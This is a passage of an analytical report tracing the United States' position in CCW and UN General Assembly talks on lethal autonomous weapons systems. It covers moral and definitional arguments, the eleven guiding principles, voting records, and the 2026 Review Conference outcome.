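Rocket defence is also a favourable example for autonomous weapons, because rockets look and move unlike most civilian objects. A weapon that targets people would have to distinguish fighters from civilians who resemble them, and recognise when a fighter is trying to surrender. The delegation had told the April 2015 meeting that Pentagon policy barred autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets without higher approval. Its 2019 analysis nevertheless covered weapons that could attack enemy forces entering an area.

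### The moral objection

Many opponents would object to a machine deciding to kill someone even if it never made a mistake. In August 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) gave this objection a legal basis in the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that appears in the CCW's preamble. The clause refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch argued that the clause obliges states to consider the moral implications of new weapons.

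The United States had answered in April 2015 that the clause was relevant to the ethical debate but did not prohibit any particular weapon. The delegation acknowledged concerns that autonomous weapons might make war easier to start, or might kill where a person would have shown mercy. It replied that this depended on the weapon and how it was used, and that such weapons might also make governments more willing to send peacekeepers. It also said that armed conflict violates human dignity whatever the weapon.

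In 2018 it went further and wrote that developing or using a technology that better protects civilians is likely to be more ethical than refraining. Ford likewise treated whether machines can make correct decisions as a matter for testing. These replies are persuasive if the number of deaths matters most, but they do not address the view that a person should never die by a machine's decision, which better test results would not change.

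### Too early to define or ban

Meier told the April 2015 meeting that it was premature to determine where the talks might or should lead, much as Wood had told the First Committee the previous October. The US working paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.7) applied the same reasoning to definitions. It argued that states normally write a legal definition to fit a particular rule, and that they had not agreed to negotiate a rule. Drafting a definition with a ban in mind, it argued, would turn the meetings into a negotiation over what to include before anyone understood the issues.

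The delegation proposed that states instead describe the general characteristics of LAWS and focus on how people use a weapon rather than how sophisticated its software is. It compared the software to a rocket engine, since the legality of a rocket depends on what it does in combat and not on whether its fuel is solid or liquid. It warned that a definition based on a type of algorithm would soon be out of date. This is a sensible warning about how to write a definition, but the Pentagon's own functional definition, which the delegation included in the paper, avoids the problem.

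The US position on definitions also made a treaty harder to reach. In 2015 the delegation said nobody could claim that customary law prohibited LAWS, since states disagreed about what they were. In 2017 it called a working definition unnecessary. In 2020 Ford doubted that anyone could define the category well enough to ban it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which Mary Wareham delivered in June 2019, countered this argument by asking why states should discuss best practices for weapons that supposedly did not exist.

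The United States did not object to every binding agreement in the CCW. In the November 2014 statement in which he called it premature to decide the outcome on LAWS, Meier said his government still preferred a legally binding protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines. On LAWS, its reasons gradually went beyond timing. By September 2020, in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the delegation was "not persuaded that a new treaty is necessary" because existing IHL was adequate. It added that new technology could make written conclusions obsolete.

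Ford also argued that a ban would be hard to enforce. An inspector would have to examine a weapon's software to learn whether the weapon could attack without human approval. Governments would be unlikely to hand over the code of their best weapons, and could change it after the inspection. A ban without inspections would restrain conscientious governments while others ignored it or refused to join. Ford most expected Russia and China to do this, and pointed out that Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons despite a treaty with inspections.

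This is a serious problem for a ban that depends on what a weapon's software can do, but less so for rules about conduct, such as a ban on attacking people without human approval, because investigators could sometimes check compliance after an attack. Ford's argument also partly applies to the American alternative, because outsiders cannot easily verify a secret national weapons review. He wanted the GGE to have more time and warned that moving the discussion elsewhere could make matters worse. Wareham had already told the same governments that states wanting a treaty would pursue one elsewhere if the CCW did not begin negotiations.

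## What the United States did when decisions were taken

The CCW works by consensus, so every mandate it has adopted on LAWS had American agreement. The wording of each mandate therefore shows roughly how far the United States would let the talks go, although it also had to satisfy Russia and every other government with doubts. Votes in the General Assembly are easier to interpret because the UN publishes how each state voted.

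### From informal meetings to a formal group

In November 2013 the CCW states agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting on LAWS in May 2014. They later added five-day meetings in April 2015 and April 2016. None of these meetings could bind any state. The chairs, from France and then Germany, wrote the reports on their own responsibility, so no government had to accept the wording. Supporting the meetings required the United States to concede very little.

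The 2016 meeting also sent recommendations to the Fifth Review Conference, which accepted them that December and created the GGE. The group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" concerning LAWS, taking account of all past, present and future proposals. Those options included a treaty and taking no action. If the experts recommended a treaty, the parties would still have had to agree separately to negotiate one.

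The United States joined the consensus. Michael Meier had told the April meeting that his government wanted substantive discussion to continue in the CCW, and the new mandate provided for that. Russia doubted that the subject was ready for a formal group but chose not to block it. The text of the decision does not show that the United States had wanted the group and Russia had only tolerated it.

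### The deadlock of 2018

The Group of Governmental Experts lost half its meeting time in 2017 but met for ten days in 2018, in April and August. At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the parties negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia refused to negotiate a treaty.

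The group's report listed four possibilities: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on guidelines and good practices, and no new legal measures. In November the parties renewed the discussions and gave the group seven days to meet in 2019, but the proposal for negotiations did not advance.

This was the first real test of the American position. Until then, the delegation could call a treaty premature without having to reject one. Once three governments had proposed a negotiating mandate, saying it was too early had the same effect as refusing. It is less clear how firm the refusal was, because five governments objected and any one of them could have blocked the proposal. The United States never had to show whether it would have kept refusing on its own.

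### The eleven guiding principles

The same August 2018 session produced ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 the GGE added an eleventh, on the interaction between people and machines, and that November the parties endorsed the whole set, which is not binding.

Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any future lethal autonomous weapons systems. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use a weapon, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and forces must operate new weapons within a responsible chain of human command. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Other principles cover hacking, theft by terrorists, and risk assessment during design and testing.

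Much of this matched what the United States had been asking for. In 2016 Meier had sought a non-binding document on weapons reviews, and the principles included such reviews. The relevant principle begins "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so the United States, which denies having a general legal duty to review its weapons, could accept it without conceding that duty. Under another principle, states should consider how the new technologies might help armies comply with IHL, which had been the subject of the American paper on humanitarian benefits.

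Under the eleventh principle, human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law, and its "quality and extent" should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. This is close to the American idea of appropriate judgment. The principles refer to control only in the phrase "command and control", and do not require a person to control each attack. The resemblance doesn't prove that American delegates wrote the text. Governments that wanted a treaty also accepted the text, some of them as a first step.

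Human Rights Watch called the principles inadequate and continued to demand a treaty requiring meaningful human control. The radar-hunting Harpy illustrates the objection. The principles do not name any weapon that a state would have to give up, so a government could field the Harpy and comply with all eleven, provided that it reviewed the weapon, guarded it against theft and hacking, and kept a commander answerable for the launch.

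### A code of conduct and other substitutes for a treaty

Wood had left Geneva by the time the next Review Conference approached. On 2 December 2021, at the last GGE session before the conference, the State Department lawyer Josh Dorosin rejected a new treaty and said that the best way forward was a non-binding code of conduct, which would help states behave responsibly and comply with the law. Earlier American proposals had dealt mainly with weapons reviews, but his was a general alternative to the treaty that others wanted.

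The Sixth Review Conference, held two weeks later, adopted neither idea. According to United Nations (2022), it agreed that the GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols. Both sides could cite this mandate in their favor, treaty supporters for its mention of protocols and the United States for the word "possible".

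In March 2022 the United States proposed principles and good practices jointly with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The document restated existing law and added advice on matters such as testing, training and legal reviews. A year later the same governments, with Poland, rewrote much of it as draft articles, which included prohibitions, for example on autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. But international humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so the articles would have required armies to give up little or nothing that they could lawfully use.

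The American position is more precise in the joint papers than in the speeches. The United States could accept the word "prohibition" and even a text laid out like a treaty, as long as the content repeated existing law and the parties did not commit themselves to a binding instrument. Because Canada and Japan had signed the same proposal as the United States, treaty campaigners could no longer describe the dispute as one between the big arms producers and everybody else.

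The American initiative with the most signatures was outside the CCW. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It covers all military uses of AI, not only weapons. Governments that endorse it undertake to conduct legal reviews of weapons, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It was revised in November 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it.

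The declaration is not binding and doesn't provide for inspections, so Ford's doubts about enforcing a ban apply to it as well. Ford had also warned against moving the discussion of LAWS out of the CCW. The State Department could answer that its declaration had a different and much broader subject. Working through the declaration was still convenient for the United States, which wrote the first draft and did not need the consent of Russia or China.

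### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly first voted on LAWS in 2023, on a resolution led by Austria. The First Committee votes on a LAWS resolution each autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December. The two totals differ mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports, for instance, that five states, including Botswana and Grenada, added their support at the second stage in 2024. It also reports 152 votes in favour a year earlier.

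The table gives votes for, against and abstaining. The committee figures for 2024 and 2025 come from two articles by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 figures are for the First Committee's vote of 29 October and come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, a writer who favours a treaty.

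| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | US vote | Main request in the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Not against | Talks in New York in 2025, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Completion of the GGE's work "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Against | A move to negotiations in the CCW |

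The entry for 2024 is tentative because the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* names the three opponents (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) but not the fifteen states that abstained. The United States therefore did not vote against the resolution, but the source does not establish that it voted in favour. In 2025 the United States voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists it among the six opponents, with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The UN library's record of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives the same totals and dates the vote to 1 December.

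The resolution the United States voted for in 2023 asked for a report, not a treaty. Russia objected to the Assembly's involvement. United Nations (2023) summarizes the Russian delegate's complaint that the text was meant to undermine what states had created under the CCW. Wood was by then at the US mission in New York, but the published voting records list countries, not diplomats.

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, between the second vote and the third. That may not account for the whole change in the US vote, because the resolution had changed as well. It now mentioned future negotiations, which the Biden administration might also have disliked. US votes on separate resolutions about military AI are better evidence of a change in policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted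 against the 2025 resolution after voting for a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the 2025 resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of military AI.

The United States also hardened its position on an issue unrelated to AI, abstaining in 2024 on a resolution about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East and voting no in 2025, according to the two UN summaries. Some of the American opposition to the LAWS text may therefore have reflected a harder line towards UN resolutions generally.

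The delegation's 2025 statement to the First Committee, in the same session, was much friendlier than its vote. The delegation welcomed "significant progress" in the GGE and called the group "the best forum for multilateral work on LAWS". Nothing in the statement suggested that the United States would vote as it did. The statement and the vote are consistent if the United States objected to the Assembly giving the CCW instructions, or to the further exchanges that the resolution encouraged outside the CCW.

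That explanation works less well for 2026. That October's resolution called on the CCW itself to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States preferred that forum and could block any result there, but it still voted no, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Unless it was objecting to some other paragraph, the United States by then opposed negotiating at all.

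### The GGE's last sessions under its 2023 mandate

In November 2023, the parties had given the GGE the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the elements in a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised from session to session.

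By September 2025 Brazil had declared, on behalf of 42 governments, that they thought the draft was good enough to serve as the basis for negotiations in the CCW and were ready to start. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That was a majority of the CCW's 128 parties but far from a consensus.

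The group returned to the rolling text on 2–6 March 2026. Laura Varella covered the session in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In den Bosch told Reuters that week that progress was urgently needed, and its correspondent Le Poidevin (2026) described the document under discussion as non-binding. On 4 September, the last day of the final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that US and Russian opposition might prevent any agreement.

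The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to a UN transcript of In den Bosch's later remarks to a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The Dutch foreign minister announced the result the day after the adoption. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and said campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. Løvold later described the text as heavily watered down, and wrote that the United States and Russia had gradually weakened the wording.

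Both descriptions can be true, because a report adopted by consensus contains only what every government accepted. It does not record which sentences a delegation had removed, or what it threatened to do if they stayed. The United States appears in the September decision only as one of the states that agreed.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE's mandate had run out, so the Review Conference of November 2026 had to decide what came next. Seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, issued a draft on 23 October that allowed more time, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Asked about it, a State Department spokesman told Løvold that the department did not comment on ongoing negotiations. As the conference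 opened on 16 November, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed, much of which happened behind closed doors. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark wording that someone does not accept. The text now offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another disputed sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where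 necessary". This was close to the approach of the draft articles that the United States and its allies submitted in 2023, though Løvold does not say who proposed the sentence.

Supporters of a treaty made concessions throughout Friday night. They dropped the presumption that the instrument would be a protocol, and at about two on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text contained neither expression.

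The conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts reportedly have two more years to do it. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

Løvold called this a failure, and it was one compared with Schialer's draft, but it is a small advance on the earlier mandates. In 2016 the parties asked for possible recommendations on options, in 2021 for possible measures, in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and now for the instrument itself. They still have not settled whether it will be legally binding, which has divided them since the beginning, and the United States and Russia can each still veto a binding instrument.

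Løvold blames both countries in his headline and writes that both got what they had sought, but all the specific objections he reports from the last hours came from Russia. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. While Russia held that position, American diplomats had no need to block anything themselves. They may have been just as opposed, or willing to accept the two o'clock text if Russia had given way. The vote of 29 October suggests they were just as opposed, but voting against a non-binding resolution that passes anyway is much easier for a government than standing alone in Geneva against a mandate that everyone else has accepted.
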